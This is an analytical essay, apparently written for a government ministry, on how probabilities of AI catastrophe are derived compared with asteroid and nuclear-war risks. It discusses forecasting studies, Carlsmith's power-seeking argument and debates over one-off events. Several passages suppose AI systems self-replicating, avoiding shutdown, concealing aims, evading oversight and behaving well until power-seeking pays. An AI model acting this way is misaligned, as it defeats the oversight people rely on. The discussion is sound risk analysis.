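In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader argued that if a long argument fails to persuade careful people with good records, we should doubt the argument. Another replied that the institute had picked these sceptics because they already disagreed with it. The second reader is right that we can't infer from this sample how persuasive the arguments are to superforecasters in general. But 80 hours of work barely changed the views of people who had less at stake in the answer, and that is still some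 evidence against the arguments.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's minds. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of an event and the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the risk estimate would have to be if it didn't happen.

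Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what makes a question useful with the example of a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%). This would rank among the study's better questions for the worried group, even though neither answer would bring her estimate close to the sceptics'.

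The question expected to reduce the two sides' disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Combining several questions might narrow it further, but the researchers didn't ask participants how they would respond to combinations.

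Arithmetic explains part of this. A sceptic at 0.12% can't consistently expect more than a 0.6% chance of moving to 20%, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. The same rule would let someone at 20% think it 80% likely that they will come down to 0.12%. The worried participants could therefore have expected to be reassured by 2030, but they didn't expect the answer to any of these questions to reassure them. Their median estimate would still be 2% if researchers found a solution to AI misalignment, which the participants thought only 5% likely.

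Some of the most informative questions were about other people's opinions. The worried group's median estimate would fall to 6% if highly respected alignment researchers changed their minds, and the sceptics' median would rise to 1% if superforecasters changed theirs. Learning from people whose judgement you trust is reasonable, but somebody in each group has to respond to evidence about AI first.

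Here too, most of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives. In both groups, the median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, with forecasts of 40% and 30%.

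The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better for a forecast of 2100.

The definitions may also hide part of the disagreement. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he feared, because AI systems could take permanent control while leaving many people alive and the economy growing. A ministry that counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe would need a separate estimate for it. A reader of the institute's announcement objected that one condition in the METR question was much harder to meet than the rest. If so, the question could resolve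 as "no" even after AI systems could do most of what it was meant to detect.

Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, and the ministry should be careful about scoring the groups before then. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" early but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. The worried group gave the higher median probability on 30 of the 37 questions, so early results will tend to make it look more accurate than it is.

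Even the full results may be weak evidence about catastrophe. The worried group gave an 80% chance that the government would require AI developers to test their models before release, and the sceptics gave 10%. A "yes" will favour the worried group by 8 to 1 and a "no" will favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1, so the question is a good test of which group understands AI policy better. But neither group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe depended on the answer.

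## How probabilities of catastrophe are derived for asteroids, nuclear war and AI

Scores can't show whether a figure for AI is right, so the ministry has to look at how someone derived it. People also estimate the chance that an asteroid or a nuclear war will end a civilisation, though neither has ever done so. We can therefore ask whether 3% for AI has comparable grounds.

### Asteroids

Small asteroids hit the Earth often and large ones rarely. Researchers can count the small impacts, date the craters that bigger ones left, and fit a curve relating size to frequency. Extending the curve gives a rate for impacts too rare to count. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a 2003 estimate for a large impact of about one in a billion a year, or one in ten million over a century.

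Extending a curve beyond the data is reliable only if the process behind the data also governs the extreme cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses terrorism to show how badly this can fail. Researchers compiled over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and found that deaths followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending that power law to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years.

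titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. The slope also shifted over the period, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, those two slopes give answers that differ by a factor of about 30 billion (10 to the power of 1.5 × 7).

Asteroid risk can be estimated much more reliably, because orbits don't depend on politics and the crater record includes some very large impacts. Astronomers can also estimate the risk for this century in particular by surveying the sky for individual asteroids, measuring their positions and speeds, and calculating where they will go. Suppose a survey has found 95% of the asteroids of a dangerous size, and none of those will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the other 5%, so it is about a twentieth of the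 long-run average.

Even for asteroids, part of the estimate is guesswork. titotal points out that we can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits but have no reliable way to estimate whether people would deflect it. Deflection technology might also add a danger, if someone used it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. titotal thinks this extremely unlikely, since very few people want to kill billions, the plan would need dozens or hundreds of helpers, and the Earth is a small target. That sounds right to me, but we can't check it against the record of past impacts. If the chance of such misuse this century were one in a million, it would still be ten times the natural risk that Ord and colleagues cite.

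### Nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk of nuclear war were 5% a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would have been less than 2%, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between lower figures. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is 45% at an annual risk of 1% and 92% at 0.1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

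Analysts try to learn more about the risk of nuclear war from near misses, such as false alarms and confrontations that could have escalated. They can arrange these in an event tree, which splits the path to war into branches and gives each a probability. The branches cover how often a crisis occurs, how often a crisis leads someone to launch a nuclear weapon, and how often a launch grows into a full exchange.

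Suppose historians count ten serious crises in 80 years, none of which led to war. An analyst who starts by treating every rate as equally likely, a Beta(1, 1) prior, would put the chance that the next crisis leads to war at 1/12, or 8.3%. One who starts with a Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior would put it at 0.1/11, or 0.9%. With a crisis every eight years, the first estimate implies a risk of war of about 1% a year and the second about 0.1%, from the same history. The analysts would also have to agree on what to count. A false alarm that an officer dismisses within minutes could be evidence of how close the world came to war or of how well the safeguards worked.

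The cryptographer Martin Hellman proposed that scientific bodies estimate how often nuclear deterrence could be expected to fail. According to a publication from Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, his proposal led Congress to order a study. The resulting National Academies report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviews the methods but gives no probability of its own. The committee found little direct evidence and said that expert judgement is often all that analysts have. It identified seven classes of scenario, from a deliberate first strike to an accident or a misunderstanding. The classes overlap and the list is incomplete, so an analyst can't get the total risk by adding up seven probabilities. The consequences are also uncertain, especially the effects on climate and society.

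The committee called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear". It saw more use in narrow questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given level of radiation, and it concluded that relative risks may help decision makers more than absolute ones. For example, the two analysts above would agree that halving the number of crises halves the risk, so both would prefer a measure that does this to one that costs the same but prevents only a tenth of crises. But the measure would cut the annual risk by half a percentage point on one analyst's figures and by a twentieth of a point on the other's, so a government choosing between it and a vaccine programme would still need to know whose figures were right.

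Annual figures also need care when someone extends them over a long period. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

This holds only if the risk is the same every year and one year's outcome is no evidence about the next. If the risk is 1% a year for a tense decade and 0.1% a year for the following ninety years, the total for the century is 17%. If the risk is constant but equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, the average for next year is still 1%, but the total for the century is 47%.

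A constant rate makes even less sense for AI. The AI experts' median forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply that the annual risk of extinction is about 20 times higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030. A ministry that spread the 3% evenly over the century would assign too much of it to this decade and too little to the next two.

### Carlsmith's six steps

AI has no record comparable to asteroid craters or the long list of nuclear crises, so analysts have relied more on argument. The best-known attempt to turn the argument into a number is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that can make plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith divided the path from such systems to catastrophe into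 six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters for their own probability estimates, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
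| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
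| All six, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not anyone dies. Carlsmith considers the last step largely an ethical question. A ministry that already counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe can leave out that step, which gives probabilities of 5.4% and 0.5%.

Carlsmith calls the 5% "highly-unstable". By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. When he entered low and high values for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also had general doubts, because specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

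There is now a good deal of evidence on the early steps. Carlsmith based his 65% on his own view of AI progress in 2021. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's answers imply roughly a 60% chance that the panel will agree by 2065 that AGI exists (0.8 × 0.75). That is close to Carlsmith's figure, but the survey set a higher bar for AGI than he did for his systems, which is a reason to go above 65%. Another is AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, which forecasters had thought unlikely so soon. On incentives, Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised systems might do the work without any planning. That doubt looks weaker now that AI companies sell agents that plan and carry out tasks over many steps.

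The most relevant evidence for the third step is how AI systems behave in tests. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless a system behaves well only because it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore includes a separate precondition that some systems will be able to distinguish training from use. Researchers can test whether systems have this ability, and whether they conceal their aims or evade oversight.

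But an alarming result would not necessarily raise the total. It would make the third step more likely, but Carlsmith also expects such "warning shots" to make companies and governments more careful, which would make the fourth less likely. If the third step rose from 40% to 60% and the fourth fell from 65% to 45%, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.3%. Revising the estimate after a new finding therefore requires reconsidering every later step as well.

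Some researchers have tried to strengthen the argument by proving that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems. People still dispute whether the theory of power-seeking applies to the systems that companies will build, so forecasters cannot rely on it the way astronomers rely on Newtonian mechanics to calculate an asteroid's path.

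The fourth and fifth steps depend on how people respond to failures on a scale they haven't yet faced. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The US suspension of foreign access to two of Anthropic's models showed that a government can act against an AI product, but cutting off customers is much easier than stopping a system working against its operators. A period without trouble wouldn't show that a system is safe. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term aims could behave well for years after deployment, until seeking power was worth the risk of detection.

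Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about these later steps. Their probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters were more worried up to that point. For the last three, the products are 25% and 0.5%, about a fiftyfold difference.

### Whether many steps make the answer too low

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the researcher Nate Soares calls the 5% estimate "much too low". A common objection to such estimates is that splitting an argument into many steps lowers the final probability. People are reluctant to give any one step a very high probability, and someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than about 26% from six steps, however good the argument. They may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if AI systems had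 already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, we should be less confident than we are today that humanity could stop them.

titotal gives an example from politics. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, on the grounds that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won. The likeliest mistake, titotal thinks, was to overlook how far success at one stage went with success at the next.

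Multiplication is still valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith adds that an argument with fewer steps, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Silver's stages were real hurdles that had stopped earlier outsiders who briefly led the polls.

The bias can also run the other way, depending on which outcome the analyst splits into steps. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks what it takes to avoid catastrophe, rather than what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose such a state requires four things to go right, and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The chance of reaching it is then 41%. If every failure led to catastrophe, the risk would be 59%, and the same reluctance to go above 80% would have raised the estimate.

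Two comparisons suggest how much splitting an argument into steps might change the estimate. When Carlsmith reduced his argument to three steps, he got 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%, almost the same as in his longer version, though he already knew that earlier result. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median estimates for each step.

Part of that fivefold gap may come from multiplying the medians for each step. Suppose that for a two-step argument one person answers 20% and 90%, another answers 90% and 20%, and a third answers 20% both times. The medians multiply to 4%, although the answers of two of the three people imply a risk of 18%. The ministry would learn more by asking each forecaster for the probability of each step, a direct estimate of the overall risk, and an explanation of any difference.

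### Bates and the choice of average

Bates, a health economist, argues the opposite in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, saying that people overestimate the risk because they neglect how uncertain each step is. He asked 42 people for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument, adapted to the risk from out-of-control AGI once AGI exists. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%.

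Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one took a randomly chosen person's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The geometric mean, calculated from the odds, was 1.6%. He concludes that the risk is probably below 3%.

His explanation is that one very low answer lowers the whole product, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. That is true of the typical result but not of the average. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, and these probabilities vary independently. The typical case has three of each, so the median product is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.07%, while the mean is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

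Now suppose that the steps rise and fall together, perhaps because one unknown fact about AI makes all of them likely or all of them unlikely. Half the time the risk is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and half the time it is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The mean is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 27%

The chance of catastrophe is now 17 times as high, at 27%, although nobody's uncertainty about any single step has changed. The geometric mean of the odds rises only from 0.07% to 0.11%, so an insurer who used it to set premiums would charge far too little.

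The geometric mean is useful for combining several people's forecasts of the same rare event, because it is less affected than the arithmetic mean by one very high answer, which may be wrong. That could justify using it to pool the survey's answers to each step. But Bates interprets his simulated results as worlds we might be living in, and the overall chance of catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean of the chances in those worlds. With independent draws, that mean should equal the product of the average answers, 18.7%, although Bates puts it at "perhaps around 15%". Most of the fall to 1.6% therefore comes from using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean, not from new evidence about AI.

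Drawing the steps independently is itself a problem, because a simulation can combine an optimist's answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to the next. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He repeated the analysis with only the self-described experts, with figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and with some steps merged, and low risks remained common each time. But these checks also drew the steps independently, so they couldn't reveal the problem. When he asked people for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%. That is higher than 18.7%, as we would expect if people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, though the difference could have other causes.

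Bates makes a stronger point when he says that the spread of estimates matters as well as the average. A ministry that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 53% or one in a million should act on the average of about 27% for now, but it would gain a great deal by finding out which is true. He suggests studying whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power, because answers to that question did most to separate his high-risk results from his low-risk ones. However, the spread in his survey reflects differences of opinion, and if half of a group thinks a risk is tiny, that doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that it is.

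### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is conditional on the calculation being sound. Ord and colleagues show how to correct for model error, the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a model estimates a risk at one in a million, but there is a 0.1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The corrected risk is 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the possibility that the model is wrong.

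A 0.1% chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day didn't include radioactivity. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because two pieces of software used different units.

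The correction depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest term to estimate. If that risk is one in 100,000 instead of 1% in the example above, the corrected figure is barely more than one in a million. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Physicists had run a particle collider for five years, relying on a safety analysis that treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom then pointed out that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. When they corrected the argument, they still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

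Entering a few per cent for the unknown term out of modesty can greatly overstate the risk. For example, titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, to avoid seeming overconfident, gives a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

Ord and colleagues argue that their formula would not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though no argument can prove them safe. Since there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own reasoning could be mistaken. In their main example, the correction raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who gives their reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate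 to about one in ten million.

The formula affects the estimates for the three risks differently. If the asteroid calculation is wrong, the crater record still limits how high the risk could be, and the Moon's craters are a record that doesn't depend on anyone having survived. The 80 years without a nuclear war set a weaker limit on the risk of one.

For AI, the correction could raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's overall account is badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 0.1%, his 5.1% estimate falls to 2.6%. If it is 20%, the estimate rises to 12.6%. The ministry can't use the formula to choose between 0.1% and 20%.

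The ministry should also check whether a forecaster has already allowed for the chance of being wrong. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was one in a million. If a model had produced that figure, the ministry would have to allow for the chance that the model was wrong. But a subjective probability is supposed to include the forecaster's doubts about their own reasoning, so making the same correction again could count those doubts twice. The ministry can ask how likely the forecaster thinks it is that their main argument fails, and what the risk would be if it did.

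| | Asteroids | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Many small impacts, craters from large ones, and surveys of individual asteroids | About 80 years without nuclear war, and near misses that are hard to interpret | Capability trends and tests of current systems, but no catastrophe of the kind forecast |
| Theory | Well-tested mechanics | Good physics for the immediate effects of weapons, much weaker theory of how leaders behave | Disputed arguments about whether AI systems would seek power |
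| Expert spread | Small for how often large asteroids hit, wider for how people would respond | Wide, because the estimates depend on judgement | Very wide: Carlsmith alone ranged from 1% to 40% |
| What new evidence could change | A survey could find a dangerous asteroid or rule out most of the remaining ones | Records of past crises could change the estimated chance that one leads to war | Tests could change the estimates for the early steps, and real failures could show how well people respond |

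## Whether AI risk differs from other forecasts in degree or in kind

The estimates for asteroids are the best supported of the three, and the estimates for AI are the least supported. If that is only a difference in degree, the ministry can treat 3% as a poorly supported number that better evidence could improve. Some critics think it is a difference in kind, because there is no such thing as the probability of an AI catastrophe, or because nobody could have grounds for estimating it.

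Imprecise probabilities make the distinction clearer. Take the two analysts again, one of whom had seen one accident in ten releases of AI systems and the other a hundred in a thousand. Suppose neither wants to commit to a single starting view, so each considers every starting view that counts for as much as two releases (every Beta(a, b) in which a + b = 2). After k accidents in n releases, the probability of an accident at the next release lies between

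k/(n + 2) and (k + 2)/(n + 2)

Before the first release, the range was 0 to 100%. The first analyst's range has since narrowed to 8.3% to 25%, and the second's to 10.0% to 10.2%. The two ranges differ in degree, because more releases would bring the first closer to the second.

A third analyst might set no limit on how much weight a starting view can carry. Whatever the record showed, some starting view would be strong enough to outweigh it, so this analyst's range would still be 0 to 100% after a million releases. If AI risk forecasts differed in kind from other forecasts, they would be like this analyst's. No figure would be better supported than any other, and more evidence of the same sort would never help.

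Anyone who thinks AI risk can't be given a probability can't call the risk low or say that a policy would raise it. One reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the estimates but also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and asked how they could know. Their claim makes sense if the evidence about AI is weak but still favours some policies over others, though not if the risk can't be given a probability at all.

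An argument that AI forecasts differ in kind from other forecasts has to rest on something specific to AI. Governments take the risk of nuclear war seriously, although analysts' estimates of its probability differ by more than a factor of ten. If an argument against AI forecasts would also rule out forecasts of nuclear war, it gives governments no reason to discard one and keep the other.

### One-off events

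Critics often say that a probability must be based on how often something happened in similar cases, and that extinction caused by AI has none. Narayanan and Kapoor list the reference classes people have tried: extinctions of animal species, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They think none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

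The choice of reference class can change the answer. Suppose a forecaster treats AI as the latest of eleven technologies that transformed the economy, and none of the previous ten ended humanity. If she starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior, her estimate of the probability that AI will end humanity is 1/12, or 8.3%. If she instead compares AI with 300 major inventions of every sort, her estimate is 1/302, or 0.33%. The second estimate is about 25 times lower, although both counts are accurate.

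An event can happen only once and still have a well-founded probability. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from Conan Doyle, in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. The two-thirds makes sense without repeating the stakeout because it follows from a model of what the man is doing. Forecasters have no model of AI they can trust as much, but they could have a better one than they have now.

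The reference class problem also affects forecasts that everyone accepts. An insurer can classify a driver by city, age or type of car, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimated risk by 20%. Narrower classes resemble the driver more closely but contain fewer people, and the narrowest contains only that driver. The insurer can't determine from the data how narrow the class should be. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that define it as a frequency and those that treat it as a degree of belief.

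Hájek's argument makes AI look less unusual, but it also removes an easy defence of the 3%. A forecaster might say that the figure is only a degree of belief and so needs no reference class. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which facts should constrain the belief. A forecaster who says 3% should therefore be able to explain which facts support that figure rather than 30%.

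The insurer has one big advantage over the ministry, which is that it makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that this reduces the problem, although statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. With 100,000 drivers, the insurer can find out whether age predicts accidents better than city does, and a mistake about one driver hardly matters. The ministry has a single case and can't average out its mistakes. The same is true of a government estimating the risk of nuclear war.

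The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines the forecasting group Samotsvety giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. About 17% of the things the group gives that probability happen. Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar number, which would rise or fall as the news changed. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would make better decisions over the years than one who guessed. Alexander sees no point in denying that a number with all these properties is the chance of impeachment. He says anyone who objects can call it something else, as long as they use it in the same way.

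The ministry's figures for AI catastrophe have few of these properties. Nobody can check whether forecasters are well calibrated on the subject. The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 study still disagreed widely after eight weeks, and forecasters might not agree whether an alarming test result should raise the estimate. Alexander's argument shows that a one-off event can have a meaningful probability, but not that 3% is a good estimate for AI catastrophe.

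Alexander also argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, critics who say they aren't defending the frequency view object to the 50%. They have good reason to, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. An even split gives extinction 50% if the only outcomes are extinction and no extinction, but 33% if the outcomes are extinction, permanent loss of control, and nothing terrible happening.

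But Alexander doesn't think anybody is that ignorant. We know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He accepts that people should be less sure of probabilities about AI than of those about landing on Mars, and less sure of those than of tomorrow's weather forecast, which is a difference in degree.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI's lack of a reference class a matter of degree, and they largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They object to the evidence behind today's AI estimates, which they concede could improve, though they don't expect it to. They also quote Philip Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the eurozone in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international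 agreement or a forced change of currency.

Like an AI catastrophe, a full nuclear war has no precedent, so anyone who rejects AI forecasts for that reason should also reject forecasts of nuclear war. But analysts can count past nuclear crises, which resemble the start of a nuclear war more closely than any past invention resembles superintelligent AI. AI forecasts therefore deserve less trust than nuclear war forecasts, though they aren't meaningless.

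### The growth of knowledge

If the philosopher Karl Popper was right, more evidence would not make the course of history predictable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. "We cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow," he wrote. He later published a formal proof and credited the technique to Alan Turing.

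Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, illustrated the point with a conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later.

Masrani uses Popper's argument to criticise forecasts of AI in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay against the view that improving the very long-term future should be among our highest priorities. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had told Masrani that predicting misaligned AI may be harder than predicting the climate of 2100 but isn't a different kind of problem. Masrani replies that it is different in kind, because astronomers can predict the return of Halley's Comet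 in 2061 from laws of gravity that hold everywhere and always, while forecasts of AI extend trends, and trends stop. A child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two won't be fifty feet tall at fifty. The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar distinction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) between predictions that follow from good explanations and prophecies about what nobody can yet know.

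Popper limited his conclusion in two ways. He allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, such as those economists use to test their theories. He also said his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. Whether the argument defeats a forecast of AI risk therefore depends on how much the forecaster needs to know about future discoveries.

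A forecaster often needs to know only the rate of progress. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what anyone will invent. The Stone Age forecaster could have estimated, without thinking of the wheel, the probability that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that then took four. Most forecasts of AGI similarly specify what a system will be able to do and leave its design open.

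People have also been able to forecast rates of progress, at least over short periods. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended current trends did at least as well as the forecasters, although it contained no information about future discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor see no value in forecasts of extinction, but they think people can usefully forecast benchmark scores and economic effects. They even agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would match humans by 2040, because the question defined this by graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. However, they thought policymakers could learn very little from exam results, so a capability that is easy to specify may not be the one that matters.

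Masrani is right that a trend can stop, but that possibility makes a forecast less probable; it doesn't leave the forecast without a probability. Suppose a trend has a 90% chance of continuing each year, whatever happened in earlier years. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and its chance of lasting 25 years is 7%. If the forecaster knows only that the annual chance is between 80% and 98%, the ten-year chance is between 11% and 82%, and the 25-year chance is between 0.4% and 60%. The 25-year range is so wide that a minister could do very little with it. But records of how long similar trends lasted would narrow it, so the forecast differs from a better one in degree.

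Masrani also quotes Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, which says there is no evidence that anyone can forecast anything beyond the obvious about geopolitics or economics ten years ahead. A later study by Tetlock weakens that claim, because both experts and non-experts beat simple rules when forecasting nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years.

Popper's argument has more force against the other half of the headline figure, the chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists. That chance depends on whether researchers find a way, in time, to control systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can learn this from how quickly they publish papers, because the rate doesn't show whether any of those papers will contain a working method. A forecaster can still describe the discovery by what it would do, as participants in the 2023 study did when they estimated the chance of a solution to misalignment.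 But they had far less evidence to use than someone extending a trend in computing power.

Forecasters of AI risk could still learn from past results, as other forecasters do. If a control method worked on each new generation of AI systems, they would have reason to raise their estimate of the chance that it will work on the next. They might still be badly wrong, because a much more capable system could differ in ways that the earlier tests didn't reveal.

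The argument also applies outside AI. Whether there is a nuclear war before 2100 depends on discoveries too, such as a way to track submarines or to shoot down missiles reliably. Masrani wouldn't see this as an objection, because he rejects all long-term predictions about the future of the human species. He also doubts long-range climate predictions. Drawing on Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, he says that forecasters looking 80 to 100 years ahead often lack the information they need, which makes their predictions nearly meaningless. He thinks physical laws support a more modest claim, that more greenhouse gas means more warming.

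Masrani's distinction is in effect between physical systems and human history, which includes AI, nuclear war and the emissions half of a climate projection. Daniel objects that economic and technological development would also be unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that we should do nothing about the future. He has a point, since a government that builds a power station relies on a forecast of electricity demand in 30 years, and that demand depends on what people invent.

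Forecasts of AI risk depend more on new knowledge than forecasts of nuclear war do. The weapons that would destroy cities in a nuclear war next year already exist, but the AI systems that worry forecasters most don't, and neither do the methods that might control them. This gives the ministry a reason to use a wider range for AI than for nuclear war, at least over the next decade or two.

### Forecasts that change what people do

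Forecasting an asteroid's orbit doesn't change the orbit unless someone decides to deflect the asteroid. A forecast of AI risk might change the risk itself, by alarming governments into preventing a catastrophe or reassuring companies into causing one. Some people conclude from this that AI risk can't have a definite probability.

In some cases, no published forecast of AI risk can be correct, because the forecast changes the risk. Suppose a government will tighten its rules on AI if its official forecasters publish a risk of 5% or more, and will otherwise do nothing. Any forecast of 5% or more will be too high, because the government will act and the risk will be 2%. Any lower forecast will be too low, because the government will do nothing and the risk will be 10%.

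The difficulty comes from the sudden response at 5%. Suppose instead that the risk is 12% if the forecasters publish zero, and falls by half a point for every point they publish. They can then publish 8%, because the risk will be 12% − 0.5 × 8%, which is 8%. Even with a sudden response, the forecasters can truthfully publish two figures, 10% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts. Neither figure depends on which the government chooses, and it needs both to decide whether to act.

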